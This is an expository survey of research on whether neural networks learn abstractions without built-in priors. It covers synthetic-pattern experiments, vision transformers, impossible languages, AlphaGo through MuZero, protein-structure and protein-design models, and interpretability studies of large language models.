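In Li and Webb's task, a network reads five tokens and predicts the sixth. The first three follow the pattern ABA or ABB, and the last two begin another example of the same pattern. After "cup tree cup lamp road" the answer is "lamp", and after "cup tree tree lamp road" it is "road". Li and Webb drew four different tokens at random for every sequence, so the identity of a token did not indicate the pattern. To solve new sequences, a network had to identify which earlier token the third one repeated.

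The main network was a transformer with 12 layers and about 94 million weights, the same design as the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which can draw on different positions. In the trained network, three heads in an early layer linked the third token to the earlier token it repeated. Their output was similar for all ABA sequences and different for ABB sequences, whatever the tokens were.

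To test whether the network used this information, the researchers swapped the role of the third token:

z ← z − e_ABA + e_ABB.

Here z is the activity at the third token, and e_ABA and e_ABB are its averages over 1,000 sequences of each pattern. Both sets contained the same tokens, so the difference between the averages reflects only the pattern. The researchers made this change in every layer and did not change the tokens. After "cup tree cup lamp road", a network that relies on a general representation of the pattern should now answer "road". The flip rate is the share of sequences for which the network gives the answer the other pattern requires. If the change merely damaged the network so that it guessed between the last two tokens, the flip rate would be about 50%.

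### How the data change the solution

Li and Webb varied the data in four ways.

| What varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | Most varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequences | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Tokens tied to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |
| Rules | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

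The result in the first row is the least surprising, because networks trained on 200 sequences memorised them and failed on new ones. They had therefore not learned any general rule that the swap could affect.

The second row is more informative. Suppose "cup" appears only as an A and "tree" only as a B. A network can then tell the pattern from the third token without comparing it with the first two, because "cup" means ABA and "tree" means ABB. Networks trained on such data solved new sequences of the same kind almost perfectly, so ordinary test scores didn't show that they were using a shortcut.

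Reversing the roles, so that "cup" now appeared only as a B, exposed the shortcut. Networks trained on fully tied tokens failed this test with a vocabulary of 100 tokens but passed it with a much larger one, even though the same shortcut had been available. This fits Gwern's argument about memorised sums. A network that relies on token roles has to store a role for every token, so the shortcut takes more capacity as the vocabulary grows, while comparing tokens takes about the same amount.

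The effect of adding rules is harder to interpret because the ten rules used five-token patterns such as ABCBA, while the two original rules used three-token patterns. The longer patterns may explain part of the increase.

More training can partly replace more varied data. With 50 or 100 tokens, the transformer solved new sequences early, but the role swap had little effect until much later, when the flip rate rose sharply. The researchers used no weight decay, so the delay doesn't depend on it. They attribute the early solution to simple statistics of individual tokens, but that seems incomplete because tokens in these runs carried no information about the pattern. The result could also be explained if the transformer learned a separate comparison for each of the 50 tokens.

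A larger network did worse on this measure. With 50 tokens, a two-layer transformer with about half a million weights had a flip rate of 96% when it first became accurate. The 12-layer network became accurate much sooner, but its flip rate at that point was 0%. The extra capacity apparently allowed it to learn a less general solution.

A 2022 study by Stephanie Chan and colleagues also points to the data as a cause. It found that transformers learn to pick up tasks from examples in their input when the training data have properties such as many rare categories and items that appear in bursts.

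### Removing attention

Li and Webb next removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for abstract rules. In one version, the fully connected layers had separate weights for each position. Another used one set of weights instead of three to compute attention's query, the key it is matched against, and the value that is passed on. A third replaced the multiplication that compares queries with keys with a small learned network. The first two had flip rates of 100%, and the third averaged about 90%.

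The researchers then trained a plain network with no attention. It had four hidden layers and about 17 million weights, and it received the representations of all the tokens as one long list of numbers. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, but it took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. As with the transformer, its flip rate fell as more tokens became tied to roles, and it passed the reversed-role test only with a large enough vocabulary.

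A second task gave similar results. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network had to answer "tall". Transformers solved this by giving each name and its attribute a shared internal label, which did not depend on the particular words. Swapping the labels flipped 100% of answers in both the transformer and a larger plain network. In the transformer, the rate fell to 44% when each token could appear only as a name or only as an attribute.

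These are the clearest results so far in favour of statement 4, that abstractions form without built-in knowledge of the domain. But Li and Webb's conclusion that data diversity, not architecture, is the main cause goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because they tested the modified transformers only with 10,000 tokens, where the ordinary transformer already had a perfect flip rate. Architecture might matter more when the data are less varied.

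The plain network also kept some useful structure. The same token had the same initial representation at every position, so the network didn't have to learn that "cup" in first place and "cup" in third place are the same. Its activity wasn't divided into positions, so the researchers had to add the role swap to all of it at once. The flips show that a general representation of the pattern controls the answer, but nobody has explained how the network computes it.

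The models were small and the tasks were simple. Even the transformer reproduced only part of the mechanism that researchers have found in pretrained language models. It had the attention heads that infer a rule from an example, but not the heads that language models use to apply the rule to a new case.

### Images

Computer vision offers a much larger comparison between architectures. The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), has far fewer general facts about images built in than convolutional networks do. It cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. Attention can connect any patch with any other from the first layer, so the network has to learn which connections matter.

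How vision transformers compared with convolutional networks depended on the amount of training data. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) summarises the early results. When trained on ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of the same size. After training on 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or beat the best earlier results. Larger transformers also needed more data than smaller ones. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that large-scale training "trumps" inductive bias.

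According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), Hugo Touvron and colleagues soon challenged the claim that vision transformers need enormous datasets. They trained a transformer only on ImageNet, but its best version also learned to reproduce the outputs of a trained convolutional network, so it may have acquired some of the convolutional bias from that network.

Recent comparisons don't clearly favour either convolutional networks or vision transformers. *UniConvNet* (2025), which proposes a new convolutional network, lists earlier networks of both kinds with 25 to 42 million weights, and their accuracy on ImageNet ranges only from 81.3% to 83.6%. In *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025), the original type of vision transformer reached 82.5% with 304 million weights, while the Swin transformer, which restricts attention to local windows,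 reached 86% with 197 million. The two transformers differ in several ways, but the result suggests that a bias towards local structure can still help at this scale.

Convolution still has a clear advantage when data are scarce. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compares a convolutional network with 95 million weights and a transformer with 97 million, each used in the same system for finding objects in satellite images. On one dataset, the convolutional version scored 11 points higher on a standard measure of detection, but the gap was smaller on a larger dataset.

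Similar accuracy doesn't imply similar internal representations. One way to compare representations is by how well they predict human brain activity. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) cites work by Colin Conwell and colleagues, who found that convolutional networks and vision transformers trained under matched conditions predicted activity in the human visual system about equally well. The training objective and the images affected these predictions more than the architecture did.

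A plain network has less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. If someone rearranged the pixels of every photograph in the same way, a plain network would learn the scrambled photographs as easily as the originals, because its random starting weights treat all pixels alike. A convolutional network would lose most of its advantage. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, found that plain networks nevertheless improve greatly with more data and computation. Theirs reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 82% on CIFAR-100, which are sets of small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, but only 58% on a version of ImageNet with corrected labels. More data can therefore compensate for missing structure, though far from completely on harder images.

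Plain networks can also learn structure that engineers usually build in. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) reports that fully connected networks don't develop convolution in ordinary image classification, but that on a specially designed task they learned small local filters like those in a convolutional network. These filters depend on relationships among three or more pixels at a time, such as those created by sharp edges. A network needs many examples to detect these relationships.

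### Impossible languages

Language is the classic example in arguments for innate structure. The linguist Noam Chomsky argues that children learn language quickly because they are born with a universal grammar, which rules out most conceivable languages. In 2023, Chomsky and two colleagues wrote that systems such as ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They cited a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, whose recurrent networks learned subject-verb agreement even when part of each sentence was reversed.

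Comparing how easily a network learns English and scrambled English is relevant to whether it develops its own abstractions. If it learns both equally easily, its success with English can't owe much to a bias towards human language. If it learns English more easily, it has some bias that suits English, and we need to know whether that bias is specific to grammar.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training small GPT-2 networks from scratch on altered English. The table illustrates the kinds of changes they made. It uses whole words for clarity, though they usually rearranged tokens.

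| Change | "She reads old letters in bed" |
|---|---|
| Full reversal | bed in letters old reads She |
| Shuffling within groups of three | old She reads bed letters in |
| A fixed shuffle for each sentence length | in She bed old reads letters |
| A verb marker after four words | She read old letters in bed S |

In the last example, the marker S replaces the verb ending. In the control version, the marker comes directly after the verb, as in "She read S old letters in bed".

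The researchers measured learning by perplexity on new sentences. A perplexity of 20 means that a network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. English had the lowest perplexity of the languages in its group. The languages that shuffled each sentence differently at random were hardest to learn, followed by those that used the same shuffle for every sentence of a given length. Shuffling within small groups had less effect, and reversal and counted markers had very little.

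The networks also learned to handle the counted marker in much the same way as the natural one. The researchers tested this by inserting activity from a sentence with a plural subject into the same sentence with a singular subject. In every version, replacing the activity at the subject in the early layers switched the marker from singular to plural. From about the third layer on, the number information was at the last position before the marker. This mechanism developed earlier in training with the natural rule, so the unnatural rule delayed an abstraction for number but didn't prevent it.

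### What makes a language hard to learn

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, question whether these languages test the right thing. They point out that random shuffles leave no word order to learn. With a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, a network must in effect learn many languages at once, which would be hard with or without anything like a human bias. Bowers and Mitchell consider the languages that networks learn easily more important, because reversed or partly reversed English should also be impossible for humans.

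Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that the comparison of verb markers mixes counting with distance, because the natural marker stands next to the verb and the unnatural one stands four words away. Natural languages also have distant dependencies, but these follow the structure of phrases. A fairer test would compare a marker placed after the verb's object, as in "She read it S in her warm bed", with one placed four words after the verb, as in "She read it in her warm S bed". A third objection, from *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), is that the ranking of languages by impossibility is arbitrary, because linguists have no agreed theory of what is impossible.

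Tests in other languages gave mixed results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained networks on 12 languages with matched content. In 11 of them, the natural version was easier for the networks than every altered one. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But natural Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for the networks than English shuffled in groups of three, so difficulty alone doesn't separate human languages from impossible ones.

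In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) made 54 comparisons between natural and altered text across nine languages. The natural version was easier to learn in only 28, close to the 27 expected by chance. Swapping neighbouring tokens made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but reversing whole sentences did so in only two. The researchers split text into tokens differently from the earlier studies and used different training settings, and they acknowledge that such choices could have affected the results.

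*Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects by rearranging whole words in ten European languages. A single adjustable number controls the rearrangement, from the original order through a completely irregular one to full reversal. Irregular order was consistently harder to learn, but reversal hardly mattered. The typical difference between forward and backward versions was about 6% of the effect of irregular order. Shuffling parts of words instead of whole words made learning harder still, especially in languages such as Finnish, whose words often contain many parts. Some of the difficulty in earlier experiments therefore came from breaking up words.

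*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a small study, found a different result for reversal. Its GPT-2 network reached a loss of 0.83 on English and 1.81 on reversed English. But it trained for fewer than 200 steps, whereas Kallini and colleagues saw clear differences only after about 500.

### Predictability from nearby words

Most of these results make sense if networks learn text more easily when nearby tokens predict each other. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025) tested this using local entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol given only the previous few.

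A small example shows how local entropy can change when the total information doesn't. Let x and y each be 0 or 1, chosen by a coin flip. One language contains strings of the form xxyy, and another contains strings of the form xyxy. Both have four equally likely strings, and swapping the middle two symbols turns one language into the other. In the first, a symbol matches the one before it five times out of six, so someone who sees only the previous symbol has about 0.65 bits of uncertainty about the next. In the second, it matches only half the time, so the uncertainty is a full bit. (Both figures ignore the end of the string.)

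Someya and colleagues found that higher local entropy made both altered English and artificial languages harder for networks to learn. This held for LSTMs as well as transformers, so the preference for low local entropy is not unique to models that use attention. Local entropy also explains why reversing word order matters so little, since reversed words keep the same neighbours. Kallini and colleagues attribute the preference to next-token prediction.

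This bias is generic, with no built-in notion of nouns, verbs or phrases, yet it suits human language. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) suggests strengthening it by weakening a model's memory for long stretches of text, much as a short window changed what the orbit networks represented.

Local predictability doesn't explain how a network learns rules based on phrases. For example, to turn "The dog that will chase the cat will bark" into a question, English speakers move the second "will", not the first. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2018 study in which recurrent networks learned a rule based on word order instead. In more recent work with the same data but a more realistic training objective, the networks learned the rule based on phrases. The training procedure can therefore determine which rule a network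 learns when the data allow either.

Scale may weaken the preference for natural order, but the evidence is unclear. In *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a fixed shuffle for each sentence length raised perplexity by 58% for GPT-2 but by only 17% for Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion weights. Qwen had already trained on about 18 trillion tokens of other text, so it mainly had to learn how the order had changed. Comparing Qwen models with each other avoids much of this problem, because they all trained on the same amount of text. Among them, the increase stayed at about 22% from half a billion weights to seven billion and fell only in the largest model. Previous training probably explains more of the difference between GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-14B than size does.

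### Necessary priors and priors that save data

People in these disputes often confuse the claim that learning is impossible without a prior with the claim that the prior reduces the data or computation learning requires. A single success without the prior refutes the first claim for that task, but a failure at one scale doesn't prove it, because more data might have been enough. Networks have learned the ABA rule without attention and written fluent English without a built-in grammar, so those priors aren't necessary for those tasks. The plain networks' 58% on ImageNet doesn't show whether they need convolution or attention, or just more images.

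An architecture with more built-in structure can need less data without needing less computation. In Li and Webb's experiment, the plain network needed twice as many training sequences as the transformer. But the transformer applied about 85 million weights at each of five positions, while the plain network applied 17 million once, so even with twice the data the plain network needed less than a tenth of the arithmetic in total. A smaller transformer might have needed less computation.

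Yang and colleagues trained on about 10 million English words, roughly what a child encounters in the first two to five years, while Qwen trained on more than a million times as many tokens. Children also learn from sights, sounds and conversation, and Qwen learned much more than grammar, so the ratio doesn't measure the value of an innate bias. But because of this gap, Bowers and Mitchell can accept that networks learn English and still argue that children need a strong prior. A learner limited to 10 million words could in practice need a prior to learn from so little data, even if a network trained on trillions of words does not.

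## Systems rebuilt with less knowledge built in

Most controlled comparisons of architectures use networks far smaller than today's best systems. Engineers have run less controlled versions of this experiment at full scale by rebuilding successful systems with less domain knowledge built in. The rebuilt systems often performed as well or better, but they usually also had more data, more computation or a better design, and some of the removed knowledge returned in another form.

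### The bitter lesson and Marcus's reply

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, in the long run, general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation beat methods built on human knowledge. He describes several fields in which researchers built in what they knew, which helped at first, but progress levelled off until someone scaled up search and learning instead. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only methods for discovering structure, not the structure itself, but notes that modern vision networks still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances".

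The psychologist Gary Marcus had objected to a similar claim a year earlier. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had built AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without human examples. Silver and Hassabis (2017) presented it as a step towards superhuman performance "with no human input". Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes cognition as a function of experience and of built-in algorithms, forms of representation and knowledge. A blank slate would have almost nothing but experience, whereas AlphaGo Zero's designers had also given it tree search, convolution, the rules of Go, the layout of the board and its symmetries.

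Sutton and Marcus disagree more about how to classify the facts than about the facts themselves. Sutton recommends building in search because it is a general method, while Marcus counts it as innate structure. Tree search contains no facts about Go, but it works best when choices are clear and their consequences predictable. Like convolution, it therefore falls between a generic bias and a strong built-in prior.

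### From AlphaGo to MuZero

All the Go programs in this sequence combine a neural network with tree search. The network identifies promising moves and estimates who will win, and the search uses both outputs to explore possible continuations. The table shows what DeepMind removed at each step.

| Program | Removed | Kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | – | Human games, handcrafted features, fast simulated games, rules, symmetries, tree search, convolution | Beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
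| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, handcrafted features, fast simulated games | Rules, symmetries, tree search, convolution | Beat the version that played Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Rotations and reflections of the board, settings tuned for Go | Rules, board layout, tree search, convolution | Beat a three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| MuZero (2019) | Rules within the search | Legal moves in the current position, board layout, tree search, convolution | Matched AlphaZero |

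AlphaGo Zero had both a better network and less built-in human knowledge than the version of AlphaGo it beat 100–0, so the victory can't be credited only to removing that knowledge. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rate the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The earlier version, which had beaten Lee, scored 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185. AlphaGo Master, which had AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning algorithm but kept the human games and handcrafted features, scored 4,858. So 1,119 of the 1,446 points were gained with the human knowledge still in place, and only 327 after it was removed.

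A more direct comparison used two networks with the same design. One learned to predict human experts' moves, and the other learned by playing against itself. The first predicted human moves better, but the second beat it at the game within 24 hours of training. Human examples were therefore unnecessary and, for this design, apparently led to weaker play.

Tree search mattered much more. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's network scored 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 that the earliest AlphaGo scored with search. Training also depended on search, because the network learned to imitate the moves that search favored. This supports Marcus's view that AlphaGo Zero was far from a blank slate.

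AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences from human play and later preferred new ones. But it learned "ladders", chains of captures that can run across the whole board, much later than human beginners do. The delay might be because convolution combines neighbouring points first, but we can't tell from the games alone.

The next program, AlphaZero, played chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against the chess program Stockfish, and 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against the shogi program Elmo. AlphaGo Zero had trained on rotated and reflected copies of every Go position, which taught it that these changes don't affect the game. AlphaZero trained without the copies and still beat a version of AlphaGo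 Zero that had trained for three days. However, AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go, compared with 4.9 million for that version, so the extra data may have made up for the missing symmetry.

AlphaZero normally arranged possible chess and shogi moves on a grid that matched the board. Silver and colleagues tested whether it needed this built-in structure by replacing the grid with a plain list. Training was slightly slower, but the final result was almost the same.

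DeepMind used a general training recipe for all three games but trained a separate network for each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

### Learning the rules

Marcus had also objected that these programs depended on people to supply the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, largely answered this objection with MuZero. AlphaZero's search used the rules to determine which position follows a move, which moves are legal and when the game is over. MuZero replaced all three uses with learned functions:

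s⁰ = h(observations)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns recent positions into an internal state s⁰. For each simulated move aᵏ, g produces the next internal state and any immediate reward rᵏ. From each state, f estimates the probability of each move, pᵏ, and the eventual outcome, vᵏ. During training, MuZero simulates five moves it made in an earlier game. It then adjusts all three functions so that their predictions better match the recorded rewards, the recorded outcomes and the moves that search recommended. The program still receives a list of legal moves for the real position, but not for the simulated ones.

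MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. The same algorithm also learned 57 Atari video games. Its median score was 2,041% of the human testers' score, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier program. Marcus had expected that a system able to play both kinds of game would need more built-in machinery than DeepMind's separate programs for each. MuZero was given less information about the rules than AlphaZero, which counts against this prediction. However, it used tree search, which DeepMind's early Atari program lacked.

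MuZero is strong evidence that a network can learn how one state leads to another without being given the rules. It is weaker evidence that a network will form such a submodel on its own, because its designers supplied a separate function for transitions and a search that depends on it, so the network had to learn only the transitions themselves.

MuZero's internal state does not have to correspond to the board. MuZero is trained to predict moves, rewards and outcomes, so two positions that always lead to the same predictions could share an internal state. In Go, it played as well as AlphaZero even with searches about 100 times longer than those in training. This is some indirect evidence that its model was good, because errors in a poor model would probably have accumulated over such long searches. In Atari games, the benefit of longer searches levelled off at about 100 simulations, perhaps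 because the model was less accurate. Identifying what the internal states represent requires studies of the model itself, such as *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024).

Every program from AlphaGo to MuZero used convolution. Marcus wrote that he would be astonished if DeepMind could remove it from its Go programs, without a similar substitute, and do as well after comparable training. Leela Chess Zero, the engine that Jenner and colleagues examined, has since replaced convolution with a transformer. A program can therefore play strong chess without convolution, but this doesn't show whether it can do as well with comparable training.

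### Protein structure

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts these shapes from the order of the amino acids, and its designers built in a great deal of biology and geometry. It looks up related proteins, because amino acids that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. It keeps a separate representation of every pair of amino acids and updates these pairs in groups of three, called triangles, because the distances within a triangle constrain each other. If A is 4 units from B and B is 5 units from C, then A and C can be at most 9 units apart. Its final stage is built so that rotating the protein doesn't change the predicted shape.

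AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, replaced that final stage with a more general network that starts from random atom positions and gradually removes the noise. It kept the pairs and triangles. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, removed those as well, along with the search for related proteins. Their network consists of standard transformer blocks. During training, it sees a mixture of true atom positions x and random noise ε,

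xₜ = tx + (1 − t)ε,

and learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the true structure. If one coordinate is 3 in the true structure and −1 in the noise, for example, the mixture at t = 0.25 is 0 and the correct prediction is 4. Moving in that direction for the remaining 0.75 of the path leads to 3.

The scores below measure how closely predicted shapes match the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. CASP14 is the harder test. ESMFold uses a language model trained on protein sequences instead of looking up related proteins, but keeps the pair representation. The two models marked "retrained" learned to generate structures from noise, as SimpleFold does.

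| Model | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| AlphaFold 2, retrained | 0.840 | 0.740 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| ESMFold, retrained | 0.818 | 0.627 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million weights | 0.803 | 0.611 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | 0.837 | 0.720 |

SimpleFold came close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier test but was clearly worse on the harder one, CASP14. The missing built-in knowledge may not explain the whole gap, because retraining AlphaFold 2 to generate protein structures from noise lowered its CASP14 score almost to SimpleFold's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tests favour models that make a single best guess, since each protein usually has only one correct answer. Their comparison does not include AlphaFold 3, so it can't show how much accuracy changed at that step.

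SimpleFold also has more knowledge of proteins built in than its standard blocks suggest. Its input comes from the same kind of protein language model that ESMFold uses. It groups atoms by amino acid, limits some attention to nearby amino acids, and uses local shapes that chemistry software calculates from fixed rules. Part of its loss measures errors in the distances between nearby atoms. Its architecture doesn't ensure that it treats rotated copies of a protein alike, so Wang and colleagues randomly rotated the training structures to teach it to.

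The training data matter even more. The largest SimpleFold model learned from about 160,000 experimentally determined structures and almost nine million predicted by earlier models, including AlphaFold 2. About 98% of its examples therefore came from systems with much more built-in knowledge. SimpleFold shows that a fairly general transformer can learn this knowledge from examples, but not that it could have discovered it from experimental data alone.

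### General-purpose models that design proteins

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models that design proteins using reasoning and code. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected candidates. Of 322 designs, 35 succeeded (10.9%), according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a 19% success rate. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, and the 10.9% also reflects the work of the specialised models.

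The models did better at redesigning the parts of antibody fragments that bind to a target. Of 182 new sequences, 128 (70%) bound, but here the models started from a structure that already worked. In a computer test of designing proteins around a fixed fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. In a Japanese summary, *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), oaoage adds that memorisation may have affected some of the computer tests and that the models are weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, the task for which engineers built AlphaFold 2.

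A general-purpose model can learn biology and geometry from what people have written about them, so a model without protein-specific parts can still contain human knowledge. OpenAI's description, quoted in らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), says only that the models' written reasoning and code "suggest" that they draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. For one target, the model first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction. Some of the geometry may therefore have been in that code rather than in the network's internal activity.

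### Achievements as evidence

DeepMind and Apple both started from methods that worked and then removed parts. Marcus calls this a "reductive" strategy and warns that success in a narrow category of problems doesn't show that the remaining parts are enough for others. Go, chess and shogi all have two players, fixed rules and no hidden information. AlphaGo Zero also benefited from earlier work, since ten of its researchers had worked on the original AlphaGo and its new network design came from image recognition.

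Failed attempts to remove built-in knowledge are harder to count than successful ones because they may go unpublished. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried its early Atari program on Go and never reported the failure, although he had no direct evidence. If researchers mostly publish successful removals, built-in knowledge will seem less useful than it is. Each success still shows that the task didn't require the removed part in its original form.

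In 2026, general-purpose models also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. These proofs are strong evidence against pure memorisation, because nobody had written down a solution for the models to copy. But a model might find a proof by working from its own abstractions, by combining known techniques, or by making thousands of attempts and discarding those that fail. A proof checker only confirms that each step follows from the ones before, so a verified proof doesn't show which method the model used.

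## What inspection of large language models has found

Researchers usually study how a large language model reaches an answer by picking one fact or reasoning step, finding internal activity that corresponds to it, and changing that activity to see whether the answer changes. Several findings have passed this test, but they cover only a small part of what these models do.

### Maps of places and dates

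In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places. They fitted linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity at the end of the name. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model explained about 91% of the variation in the coordinates of held-out places. Similar probes recovered the years in which historical figures died and in which songs, films and books came out.

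In their paper on defining world models, Li and colleagues object that simple word counts already contain a rough map of this kind. Suppose four German towns appear near the word "Hamburg" in 80, 60, 30 and 10 sentences, and near "Munich" in 10, 30, 60 and 80. Subtracting the second count from the first gives 70, 30, −30 and −70, which puts the towns in order from north to south without a neural network. Older methods that compress large tables of such counts capture many relationships between words almost as well as specially trained word representations do.

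The compression matters because a full table has a column for every word, and a weighted sum of that many columns could fit almost any map of a moderate number of places. This worry applies less to Gurnee and Tegmark's probes, because the largest Llama 2 model has 8,192 dimensions, fewer than the number of places, and the probes worked on names left out of their training.

A prompt containing only the name "Nairobi" gives no latitude, so the model must have stored that information during training. But it could have acquired its map of places from statistics that much simpler methods also capture. The map is therefore good evidence that training on text produces geographical representations, but weak evidence that predicting text requires a model of the Earth.

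Untrained networks are another useful comparison. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found in 2018 that probes for syntax did strikingly well on recurrent networks with random weights, but not when the probes had fewer labelled examples. A random network's activations still carry information about which word it received, so a probe with enough examples can memorise each word's usual part of speech. Testing the probe on words missing from its training examples makes it harder to succeed this way.

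None of these probes shows that a model uses its map. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons that responded to places or dates and whose weights aligned with the probes' directions. This suggests that the model uses those directions, but a stronger test would change a city's position on the internal map and check whether the model's answers about the city's surroundings changed.

### Rules that ignore the words

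Yukang Yang and colleagues studied a more abstract ability in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave language models, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights, examples of the ABA and ABB patterns that Li and Webb later taught to small networks. For example, after "cup tree cup, lamp road lamp, shoe bell", the next word should be "shoe".

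The researchers traced the answer through three groups of attention heads. Heads in early layers compare the words within each example and represent their roles, so "cup" and "lamp" are both represented as A. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of roles, predicting that A follows A and B. Later heads find the word with role A in the current example, which is "shoe".

To test this account, Yang and colleagues copied the output of individual heads from one prompt into another and measured whether the prediction moved towards the answer that the copied role implied. They also disabled the heads with the strongest effects, which made the models worse at the task. The same heads worked with arbitrary words, which suggests that the models use a general procedure rather than memorised sequences.

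This is one of the clearest examples of abstraction in a pretrained model, but the rule is very simple. The example also can't show whether the abstraction comes from attention, which is well suited to comparing words, or from training text that contains many repeated patterns. Li and Webb's experiments with plain networks address that question more directly.

### Steps between a question and its answer

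Researchers at Anthropic traced several kinds of reasoning in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built a substitute for parts of the model, which expressed the model's activity as a small number of active features, and mapped how these features influenced one another. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

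Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyme, features for a possible final word, such as "rabbit", were already active. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model ended the line with a different rhyming word. The researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, while others determined the language of the answer.

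Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, so they aren't a random sample of the model's reasoning. The interventions show that the mechanisms exist, but we can't infer from these examples how often the model uses them.

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers tested similar mechanisms on larger sets of prompts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which associates each token in the vocabulary with a direction in the model's activity. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

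J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the activity at position t and h_final,t′ is the final layer's activity at the same or a later position t′. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first would change the second. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying the activity by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last step then gives a score for every token.

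The averaging distinguishes a direction's general effect from effects specific to one text. A direction might make the word "spider" more likely in a particular sentence for reasons unrelated to spiders. If it does so on average across many texts, it probably represents something the model could express as "spider". The "J-space" consists of combinations of a few such directions, usually at most 25. Unlike probing, the method needs no labelled examples.

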